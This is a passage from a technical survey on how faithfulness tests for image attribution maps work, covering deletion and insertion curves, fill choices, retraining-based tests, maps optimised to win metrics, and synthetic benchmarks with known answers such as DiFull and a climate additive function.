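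Speckle also produces dips by chance, so the test needs control images with a single mark, with peaks counted by the same criterion. It should include marks whose effects add, marks that the network needs together and marks that duplicate each other, because patch occlusion separates the marks differently in each case.

*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, points out that a network's internal grid gives its maps spatial structure even when they contain no information about the image. The study therefore estimates the chance level by scoring random maps with the same procedure, instead of assuming that an uninformative map is uniform.

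The other approach is to blur a map by increasing amounts and find where a faithfulness test gives the best score. Muzellec and colleagues did this to choose the frequency limits for FORGrad. In their example with gradient times input, the best limit was 10 cycles per image. On an image 224 pixels wide, the finest remaining ripples would have peaks about 22 pixels apart. However, their scale starts at 224 for an unfiltered gradient, and an image of that width can hold at most 112 cycles. The scale may therefore count positive and negative frequencies together, in which case the limit is 5 cycles and the peaks are about 45 pixels apart.

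A gradient filtered to that limit contains roughly as much independent information as a 20 by 20 grid of values, or 10 by 10 on the second reading, instead of 224 by 224. Grad-CAM's usual grid is similar, with 14 by 14 cells of 16 by 16 pixels each. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) found this too coarse to show the boundaries of individual fingers. Earlier layers have finer grids, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes their maps as noisier and less specific to the class.

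The best limit varied between networks and attribution methods, so these figures do not apply to every gradient map. They also depend on the test. Muzellec and colleagues compared random maps made of one smooth blob with maps that scattered the same values over the image:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
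| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

μFidelity measures how well the attributions of random sets of pixels match the fall in score when those pixels are removed. It strongly favoured the scattered map, although neither random map contained any information about the network. Deletion alone did too, and rated the scattered map almost as highly as the real gradient. A curve based on either measure could therefore peak at too fine a scale. Insertion minus deletion had a smaller bias in the same direction, so that bias does not explain why filtering improved the scores.

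*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the size of the removed regions among the choices that affect the results of such tests. A test that removes blocks of 16 by 16 pixels cannot measure how well a map locates evidence within a block.

A sharper map can also score worse for reasons unrelated to its precision. In the sign-language study, maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fitted the fingers more tightly, but when only the highlighted region was left visible, the network's confidence fell by 97.4 percent on average. The study concludes that the sharper maps were less faithful because they left out context the network used. However, this test penalises any small region, even one containing the most important evidence.

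*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) provides a limited check of how much a fine grid adds by comparing full-resolution maps with versions stored at only 256 to 330 pixels per side. For occlusion, the deletion score changed by no more than 0.001 on two sets of images, as one would expect when each value describes a whole patch. For RISE, the change was at most 0.018 on the same images but 0.16 on a third set, so reducing the grid is not always harmless.

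*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) examines the stability of single pixels. It averages maps over 100 noisy copies of an image and certifies which pixels stay among the highest-ranked when the input changes by a limited amount. If invisible noise changes a pixel's rank, the map cannot support a claim about that exact location. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a map that ignores the network can be perfectly stable.

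## Faithfulness tests that remove pixels

Researchers usually test a map's faithfulness by removing pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording how the network's score changes. If the map is faithful, removing its top pixels should lower the score quickly. The result also depends on how many pixels are removed at once and what replaces them. Some versions of the test are almost the same calculation as an occlusion map.

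### Deletion and insertion curves

Pixel flipping replaces an image's pixels with a fill value, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and plots the score after each step. The smaller the area under this curve, as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) explains, the better the map has identified the relevant pixels. The deletion score is this area, or equivalently the average height of the curve. For an image of N pixels it is

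Deletion = (1/(N + 1)) Σₖ S(x without its k highest-ranked pixels), for k = 0 to N

The insertion score instead starts from an image with every pixel removed, restores the pixels starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the network's score over the steps, so a higher value is better. Both measures use only the order of the attributions, not their size.

A made-up image with four pixels shows how the curves behave. The network's score is 0.6 if at least one of pixels A and B is present, plus 0.25 for C and 0.15 for D. Occlusion-1 gives 0.25 to C and 0.15 to D, but 0 to both A and B, because each makes up for the loss of the other. If A and B combine through the saturating ReLU function worked out earlier, Integrated Gradients gives 0.3 to each and agrees with Occlusion-1 on C and D.

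| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1: C, D, A, B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients: A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Average over all orders | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

Removing the first pixel lowers the network's output more under Occlusion-1's ranking, but after two pixels the total drop is larger under Integrated Gradients. The insertion scores are 0.53 for Occlusion-1, 0.61 for Integrated Gradients and 0.60 for the average order.

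No ranking is best at every step, because C is the most damaging single pixel to remove but A and B are the most damaging pair. The best order for insertion also differs from the best order for deletion. The best insertion order is A, C, D, B, which restores one of the duplicates first and the other last. Its insertion score is 0.69, but its deletion score is 0.67, which is worse than the average order's.

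Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that a single ranking can be best at every step if the best set of each size contains the best set of the next smaller size. They call this condition monotonicity and consider it unrealistic for many real models. They point out that anyone who draws a single map of relative importance implicitly assumes monotonicity.

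### Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits

Ancona and colleagues found the same crossover in a real network, a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits. For an image of a 0, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space inside the ring, and Occlusion-1 did not. The Integrated Gradients map looks more sensible. To check, they set pixels to zero one at a time, following the order given by each map.

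Removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that the pixels in the middle of the ring duplicate one another, like A and B above, so the score hardly changes until several are removed.

To test this systematically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A map satisfies it if, for every set of n pixels,

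sum of the n attributions = S(x) − S(x without those n pixels)

Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity-N, where N is the number of pixels in the image, because Sensitivity-N is the same as completeness. None of the methods compared satisfies the property for all n unless the model is linear or behaves as if it were. Sensitivity-1 requires each pixel's attribution to equal the fall in score when that pixel alone is removed. Sensitivity-2 then requires the falls for any two pixels to sum to the fall when both are removed, which fails if the pixels duplicate or depend on each other.

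Since no map can pass at every n, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each came. For each image and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels and computed the correlation between the sum of the attributions and the change in score from removing those pixels. They increased n from 1 to about 80 percent of the input and averaged the results over about 1,000 samples per dataset. The tests covered two kinds of network for handwritten digits with four activation functions, a small network for colour photographs, InceptionV3, and two networks that judge whether a film review is positive.

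In the four-pixel example, we can compute the correlations over all possible sets:

| Pixels removed together | Occlusion-1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −0.26 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.87 | 0.90 |

The example is exaggerated, because 60 percent of its score comes from duplicates. In the real tests, Occlusion-1 was best for the smallest sets, and in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as n increased. On simple networks it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Occlusion-1 for finding the few most important pixels and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for the joint effect of many. For the simpler film-review network, all the methods agreed and the correlation reached its maximum for almost every n, because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

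The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the test and Occlusion-1 both used zero as the fill value and Integrated Gradients used it as the baseline. But it provides little evidence about patch occlusion. A square patch 100 pixels wide contains 10,000 neighbouring pixels, and a random draw of 10,000 pixels from a photograph almost never produces such a patch. For large n, Sensitivity-n therefore measures how the network responds to the removal of pixels scattered over the whole image, not to the removal of an object or one of its parts.

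### Single pixels, patches and segments

Removing single pixels favours fine maps in the deletion test and coarse maps in the insertion test. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, report both scores for 3,000 photographs, with black as the fill:

| Map | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.039 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.154 |
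| Plain gradient | 0.076 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.257 |
| RISE | 0.103 | 0.431 | 0.125 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.453 | 0.139 | 0.563 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of the methods compared. Its highest-ranked pixels are scattered, so removing them leaves black dots across the photograph, which can disrupt a network's prediction wherever they fall. Restoring the same pixels to a black image produces isolated specks that the network cannot recognise.

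Responses inside the network support this explanation. Zhang and McMillan compared how the last feature block of VGG16 responded to partly restored images and to the intact photograph. The cosine similarity was 0.26 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for RISE. Duplicate evidence can also produce a good deletion score and a poor insertion score, as the order A, B, C, D shows in a mild form. But it would not explain why random scattered maps did so well on deletion in Muzellec and colleagues' tests.

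*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings, which avoids the black dots. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the score again fell fastest at first with Integrated Gradients, but then the decline stalled. Ancona and colleagues found the opposite order for digits, where Integrated Gradients did better later. The review connects the pattern with adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it, and notes that occlusion did not encounter them. A steep early fall may therefore mean that a map highlights pixels where the network is vulnerable to small changes, rather than the evidence for the class.

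Removing whole patches reduces the effect of speckle because the test sums or averages the attributions within each patch. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided photographs into 4, 16 or 64 patches and correlated each patch's total attribution with the fall in the network's score when they removed it. Coarse methods of the Grad-CAM family did slightly better with few patches. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, close to chance. The methods ranked similarly at each patch count, with rank correlations of 0.93 between 4 and 16 patches and 0.90 between 16 and 64.

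Another problem is that the network can get information from the shape of the hole when segments follow the outlines of objects. A dog-shaped grey area is still recognisable as a dog.

### How the fill value changes the ranking

As with patch occlusion, the score may fall just because the altered image is unlike the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats this as one of the most serious flaws of pixel flipping, and its comparison on VGG-16 includes removing pixels in random order. The curve for random removal shows how far the score falls when no attribution map is used to choose the pixels.

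*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the September 2026 study of breast scans, measured how much the fill matters. Its "black" and "white" lay outside the range of values in the test scans. Attention masking leaves the image alone and makes the network, a vision transformer, ignore the chosen patches. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. Lower deletion scores are better:

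| Map | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The top-scoring method changes from Gradient Attention Rollout to Grad-CAM, and then the two tie, but their confidence intervals overlap under every fill, so this change could be chance. The effect of the fill is clearer for HiResCAM, which looks no better than a random order with black but is clearly better with attention masking. Black patches lowered the network's confidence so much that it hardly mattered which patches the test removed. The study included neither Integrated Gradients nor occlusion, and attention masking is not available for convolutional networks.

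Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network. They built 40 versions of pixel flipping by combining five fills, four numbers of segments and two ResNet-50 networks, and used each version to rank the same methods on 100 photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the highest-ranked segments first, and 23 when they removed the lowest-ranked segments first.

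In one example with three methods, Integrated Gradients ranked best when the highest-ranked segments were removed first and the gaps were filled with pieces of other training photographs. It ranked worst when a diffusion model filled the gaps. When the lowest-ranked segments were removed first, it ranked worst with the photograph pieces and best with the diffusion model. Blücher and colleagues note that anyone who wants to promote a method can choose the version of the test in which it wins.

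The choice of fill affected how fast the score fell when pixels were removed in random order more than any other choice did. One cannot tell which fills are safe by looking at the filled images. The two networks had the same architecture, but one had been trained on heavily altered images, and it stayed confident even when flat patches of the average colour covered much of the photograph.

Blücher and colleagues propose a remedy that combines the two directions of removal. Let R be the area under the curve for a random order. Removing the most important segments first can lower the area by at most R, and removing the least important first can raise it by at most 1 − R. A fill that destroys confidence quickly makes R small and leaves little room for differences in the first test, and a gentle fill does the same to the second. Their symmetric relevance gain is

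SRG = area with the lowest-ranked removed first − area with the highest-ranked removed first

Its maximum is 1 for any R, and a random map gets 0. When a test uses the same fill for both curves, this measure equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, because restoring pixels from the top of the ranking produces the same images as removing them from the bottom. In the four-pixel example, it is −0.06 for Occlusion-1 and 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. The 40 versions gave only 7 different rankings by this measure, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Even where the versions agree, the ranking could be wrong, because all 40 could share a bias.

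### Tests that repeat the occlusion map

One such bias favours occlusion. Some tests remove one patch at a time, record how much the score falls, and correlate the falls with a map. A patch occlusion map made with the same patches and fill is the list of those falls, so its correlation is 1 for any network. Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison of Grad-CAM with occlusion maps was a test of this kind, as is Hesse and colleagues' patch test. Such tests can compare other methods with one another, but they cannot show that occlusion is better than any of them.

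Removing pixels cumulatively makes a test less closely related to occlusion, but the two are still related. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) suggests comparing every map with the best possible order of removal, found by brute-force search, and notes that this order is related to occlusion. If the search picks the most damaging patch at each step, its first choice is the maximum of the occlusion map. Later choices can differ from the map's ranking because they depend on which patches have already been removed.

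Blücher and colleagues tried to measure the advantage. They divided each photograph into 25 segments and filled the gaps with a simple algorithm that extends the surrounding colours. The table gives the symmetric relevance gain on a standard ResNet-50:

| Map | SRG (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same fill as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour as fill | 0.40 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 |
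| Occlusion of one segment at a time, same fill as the test | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |

Computing the Shapley values with the fill that exactly matched the test's, instead of the worst match, improved their score by 0.07. Even with the worst match they did better than every other method, and Blücher and colleagues conclude that the fill does not dominate the result. But the check was incomplete, because the Shapley and occlusion maps still used the same 25 segments as the test, while the gradient methods produced one value per pixel, which the test averaged within each segment. Integrated Gradients was also run only with its default zero baseline. Single-segment occlusion leads Integrated Gradients by 0.10, barely more than the effect of the fill on the Shapley values, so part of that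 lead may come from using a fill that matches the test's.

Integrated Gradients does not always score better when its baseline matches the value used to fill removed pixels. In the patch test of Hesse and colleagues, which filled patches with zero, it scored 0.255 with a uniform-noise baseline and 0.196 with a zero baseline.

### Retraining, better filling and fine-tuning

ROAR (remove and retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, deals with unnatural images by including them in the training data. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images, trains a new network on what remains, and repeats this with more pixels removed. If the new network's accuracy drops sharply, the missing pixels were informative. By this test, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking.

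One objection to ROAR is that it tests networks retrained for each attribution method rather than the network that the maps explain. The retrained networks can learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If a photograph contains two copies of the evidence and the original network used only one, a faithful map will highlight that copy. After that copy is removed, the retrained network will use the other, and the map will fail the test.

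The holes can also leak information about the class. If a map's top pixels trace the outline of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole in every bird photograph. A retrained network can learn to recognize birds by these holes, in which case removing pixels would add evidence. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it trains many networks for every map it tests.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, introduce ROAD (remove and debias) to address the conflicting rankings and the computation that retraining requires. ROAD tests the original network without retraining it. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which hides the edges of the holes.

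Such a fill repairs an isolated missing pixel almost perfectly, because the neighbours contain nearly the same information, but only smears colour across a large gap. Removing the pixels a speckled map selects may therefore seem to have no effect, whereas filling them with black exaggerates the damage. A generative model can fill larger gaps but, as in occlusion maps, may redraw the missing evidence. Blücher and colleagues obtained contradictory results with a diffusion model, which shows that realistic filling alone does not settle the ranking.

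Hesse and colleagues retrain only once. They fine-tune a network on photographs, half of which have one random patch out of 16 set to zero, and then run the patch test on it. All the maps explain the same network, images with one missing patch are familiar to it, and the position of the hole says nothing about the class. They call the result the in-domain single-deletion score. The table compares it with the same test on the original ResNet-50 and with ordinary cumulative deletion, which they scale so that higher is better:

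| Map | Cumulative deletion | One patch, original network | One patch, fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 |

RISE beats Integrated Gradients by a factor of three in cumulative deletion but loses to it in the patch test. Integrated Gradients was already ahead under single removal on the original network, though only by 0.016, so switching from cumulative to single removal explains more of the reversal than fine-tuning does.

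A related experiment suggests why. Absolute values did better than signed ones in cumulative deletion, but when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every step, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input became the best methods. The usual test computes the map from the intact photograph but judges it by what happens when most of the photograph is missing, and by then the signs may be out of date.

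A drawback of fine-tuning is that it changes the network. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs rose only slightly, from 76.1 to 76.9 percent, but its accuracy with the most damaging patch missing rose from 41.9 to 54.0 percent. The fine-tuned network therefore depends less on any single patch than the original. Hesse and colleagues checked that the two networks gave similar outputs and similar Grad-CAM maps, but a map that is right for one network can still be slightly wrong for the other.

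The 16 patches are also large, each measuring 56 by 56 pixels on a photograph 224 pixels wide. Integrated Gradients therefore beats RISE on totals over big squares, in which much of the speckle cancels out, and this result is not evidence that its pixel-level detail is correct. Even the best version reaches only 0.255 on a scale where 1 is perfect. BagNet, a network designed to make the contribution of each small patch explicit, reached 0.797 with its own built-in maps.

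### RISE and Integrated Gradients on four networks

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The October 2026 experiments of Møller and colleagues show how much depends on the network. They scored 1,000 photographs by insertion minus deletion, with a blurred image as the fill for insertion and zero for deletion. Ra-NEM is their own method:

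| Network | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Ra-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.607 |
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.395 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.468 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.506 |

RISE performs better than Integrated Gradients on the two older convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, but worse on ConvNeXt and ViT. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth maps suit networks like the first two but work less well for networks that begin by cutting the image into patches, as ConvNeXt and ViT do.

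The ConvNeXt result also depends on the fill. In a separate comparison on that network, RISE scored higher than Integrated Gradients with noise (0.266 against 0.138), zero (0.267 against 0.191) and blur (0.198 against 0.160). It scores lower when blur and zero are combined. The gap is larger on ResNet-50 and VGG16, and the earlier ResNet-50 results of Muzellec and colleagues are consistent with this.

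The evidence on ordinary patch occlusion is more limited. In the ResNet-50 tests by Muzellec and colleagues, whether it beat Integrated Gradients depended on the fill. RISE is not a substitute for patch occlusion in these comparisons, because it can detect duplicate evidence that a single sliding patch misses. It is also slow, taking about 140 times as long as Integrated Gradients in the tests by Møller and colleagues.

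### Maps made to win the test

Ra-NEM optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly. Møller and colleagues leave the network they want to explain unchanged and train a second, smaller network to rank the pixels from the first network's activations. For each training photograph, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels, replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and reward the second network if the first still assigns the original class a high probability. A hard cut-off at rank k has no useful gradient, so during training they add random noise to the ranking and use a smooth approximation of the cut-off.

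After training on 10,000 photographs, Ra-NEM produces a map in a few thousandths of a second. It scored highest on three of the four networks but well below RISE on VGG16. It also needed to replace fewer pixels to change the predicted class: 16.8 percent on ResNet-50, compared with 24.2 percent for RISE and 31.3 percent for Integrated Gradients. But that test filled pixels with zero, one of the fills used in Ra-NEM's training. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method was trained on that score.

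Zhang and McMillan show that such a map can be badly wrong. They optimised the insertion curve for each photograph separately, using five nested masks of increasing size. The insertion scores, 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet-50, were far above those of any established method, but the maps were fragmented and their deletion scores were the worst in the comparison on both networks. When they replaced the photograph with an all-black image, the optimiser still made the network predict the requested class in 94.7 and 97.1 percent of cases, by drawing patterns with the mask itself.

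They call the underlying failure pathway rerouting: the partly restored image gets the right class through internal features that the network did not use for the original photograph. To detect it, they look for the channels in the last feature block that support the original prediction. They switch off one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the probability most, until the probability has halved. Then they repeat the insertion test with those channels off and calculate

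ρ = insertion score with the channels off / ordinary insertion score

A low ρ means the score depends on the features behind the original prediction. ρ was 0.36 for RISE on VGG16 and 0.38 on ResNet-50, but 0.79 and 0.82 for the directly optimised maps. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left the scores almost unchanged.

Zhang and McMillan then blocked every optimisation step that would push an internal response further from its value for the intact photograph. On VGG16, ρ fell to 0.36, the same as for RISE, and the insertion score fell from 0.729 to 0.512, still above RISE's 0.431. So at least 0.2 of the original insertion score on that network came from steps the constraint rules out. The measure can be used to rank methods, but it has no threshold for calling a map faithful. Using it also means treating the responses to the intact photograph as the right reference,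 although every removal test changes them to some extent.

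## Tests with a known answer and tests on altered networks

Removal tests can only compare maps with one another, because nobody knows which pixels a network used in an ordinary photograph. Researchers therefore build a task or a network in which they know which pixels can matter, and check the map against those pixels. A cruder check is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the map changes.

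### Four photographs in a grid

The four-photograph images that Rao and colleagues used to test blurring come from a task called the grid pointing game. The localization score is again the share of positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. They used only photographs that the network had classified with a probability of at least 0.99, so each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. They made 2,000 maps with each method.

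The answer in this game is still only a good guess. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the network's score for the dog at the top left also depended on features of the dog at the bottom right. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore describe the network correctly, but it loses points in the game.

Rao and colleagues changed the network to make the answer certain. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final layers. No pixel outside the top-left photograph can then affect that photograph's score, so any attribution elsewhere is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class. In DiPart, a less artificial variant, the whole grid passes through the convolutional layers together, so pixels just across a border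 keep some influence.

The table summarises the results on VGG19 and ResNet-152. The description of occlusion at the pixel level comes from VGG19.

| Method | Grid game, pixel level | Grid game, last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Poor | About as good as Grad-CAM | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| Patch occlusion | Good for about half the grids, noisy for the rest | Considerably better | Good at every layer, slightly lower in later ones |
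| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Good | Credits both copies of the class |

Integrated Gradients always passes DiFull because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero along the whole path, which makes the pixel's attribution zero. Patch occlusion makes errors only where a patch straddles a border between photographs. At the pixel level, the patches were 16 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, so attribution could spread at most 8 pixels into a neighbouring photograph 224 pixels wide. In the last convolutional layer of VGG19, each photograph occupies 14 by 14 positions, and the patches were 5 positions wide and moved 2 at a time.

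We can estimate how much this leak lowers the localization score. Suppose that every position in the right photograph contributes equally and that each position on the map gets the average over the patches covering it. The score is then 0.98 at the pixel level and 0.90 in the last layer, which fits the slight decline that Rao and colleagues observed.

DiFull cannot show whether a map is correct within a photograph. A random scatter of positive values confined to the correct photograph would score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore describe a good DiFull score as necessary but not sufficient. Guided backpropagation also passes, although its maps barely depend on what the network has learned.

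### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients in the grid game depends on where researchers usually apply the two methods. Grad-CAM explains only the layers after the last convolution, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network down to the pixels, a much harder task. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, the earlier version of the study, Rao, Böhle and Schiele proposed running every method at the same layers. They treat the network up to a chosen layer as fixed preprocessing and the responses in that layer as the input to explain. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM localized about equally well.

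For a ResNet, arithmetic explains the tie. Its final layers have the form for which class activation mapping is exact, so the score is linear in the responses Aᵢⱼₖ, apart from a constant. With a baseline of zero responses, Integrated Gradients gives

attribution of Aᵢⱼₖ = wₖAᵢⱼₖ / Z

where Z is the number of positions. Added up over the feature maps, these values are the class activation map divided by Z. Occlusion-1 gives the same values and patch occlusion a blurred version of them, while Grad-CAM gives the same map without its negative values and up to a constant factor. VGG19 has several more layers after its last convolution, so there the agreement is only approximate.

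Computing Integrated Gradients at the last layer makes the map coarser, since ResNet-152 has only one position there for every 32 pixels of image width. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps computed closer to the pixels explain more of the network, in finer detail, but often localize worse. Their other remedy, smoothing the pixel-level map, also loses detail.

Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every layer when it passed credit only through positive contributions in the convolutional layers. But Rao and colleagues also built a version of the network with two extra units whose effects cancel out, leaving its scores exactly the same. In that version, the positive-only rule moved nearly all the credit to the photographs that could not affect the score. Such a change cannot alter the attributions from Integrated Gradients, because they depend only on the function the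 network computes.

### A climate task with a known formula

DiFull identifies pixels that cannot matter but not how much the others contribute. For that, researchers can make up the function that the network has to learn. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, used maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid cells and defined the output as

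F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here xᵢ is the departure from the usual temperature in cell i. Each Cᵢ is piecewise linear with five break points and passes through zero at xᵢ = 0. With a zero baseline, the true contribution of cell i is therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They generated a million temperature maps with the same spatial correlations as real observations and trained a fully connected network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them. On the rest, the network explained slightly more than 99 percent of the variance in the output, compared with 65 percent for a linear regression. They then correlated each attribution map with the true contributions:

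| Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 |
| Gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | about 0.8 |
| Gradient times input, linear regression | about 0.55 |
| Plain gradient | almost 0 |
| SmoothGrad | almost 0 |

The last two rows show how much sensitivity can differ from contribution. In one example, the plain gradient had the wrong sign over much of the eastern tropical Pacific.

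The tie between Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 is weak evidence about how they compare on images, because F contains no interactions. For an additive function, both methods give exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so both would have scored 1 if the network had learned F perfectly. Apart from numerical error in the integral, their errors must come from differences between the network and F. The methods disagree in two cases, when evidence is duplicated and when the network needs pieces of evidence in combination, and neither case occurs in this benchmark.

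### Circular and square frames

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), a later benchmark by the same group, does use a convolutional network. Each image is 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames of random number, size and position. Frame pixels are 1 and all others are 0. The network classifies each image by which kind of frame covers more area. After training on 450,000 images, it was right on slightly more than 99 percent of 50,000 others.

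With a blank image as the baseline, the pixels of circular frames count in favour of the answer "circular" and those of square frames against it. In one example, two square frames covered 270 pixels and a circular one 180. The true map for the answer "square" is then positive on the squares, negative on the circle and zero elsewhere. The correlations in the examples shown were:

| Method | Correlation with the truth |
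|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, combined rules | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Deep SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive contributions only | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Integrated Gradients mostly gave the frames the right signs, but its values were noisy. The positive-only rule produced smooth maps but gave every frame the same sign. The combined version uses this rule only in the convolutional layers and keeps the signs in the fully connected ones. It performed best, and continued to do so across many images.

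Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of the noise to shattered gradients. Some of it may also reflect which features the network uses. To tell a circle from a square, the network could rely more on corners and curves than on the rest of a frame. A map that showed this correctly would score lower, because the benchmark's ground truth credits the whole frame. The network's 99 percent accuracy does not rule this out. The benchmark therefore favours methods that smooth their values within a frame, like the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that did well on the photograph grids.

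The 2022 study did not test patch occlusion, so these results do not show whether it would have done better or worse than Integrated Gradients. With thin frames close together, its result would depend heavily on the patch size.

### Shifting the input by one

The same study then subtracted 1 from every pixel, which turned frame pixels into 0 and background pixels into −1. To compensate, it changed the constants in the network's first layer:

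new constant = old constant + sum of the filter's weights

The altered network gives exactly the same answer for a shifted image as the original network does for the original image, but its Integrated Gradients map with a zero baseline was very different. The bodies of the frames received no attribution because their pixels now equalled the baseline, and only the outlines stood out. A new network trained on shifted images gave much the same result.

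A baseline of −1 restores the original map, just as converting the baseline along with the input did for temperatures in kelvin.

Occlusion would have the same problem with its fill value. Covering part of a frame with zeros would change nothing, and covering the background with zeros would add a solid block of the frame colour.

### Whether the answer belongs to the task or the network

Synthetic benchmarks specify which pixels are relevant to the task, but an attribution map should show which pixels the network uses. These can differ even if the network makes no mistakes. Suppose pixel 1 contains a signal of 2 plus noise of 1, pixel 2 contains only the same noise, and the network computes x₁ − x₂ = 3 − 1 = 2. Pixel 2 has no statistical relation to the signal, but the network needs it to cancel the noise. With a zero baseline, both Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 assign 3 to pixel 1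 and −1 to pixel 2.

Statisticians call an input like pixel 2 a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and many other methods for giving importance to suppressors. This criticism is fair if the goal is to find which pixels carry information about the target. A physicist who read pixel 2 as a precursor of the event, for example, would be wrong. But the map describes the network correctly, since removing pixel 2 changes the output.

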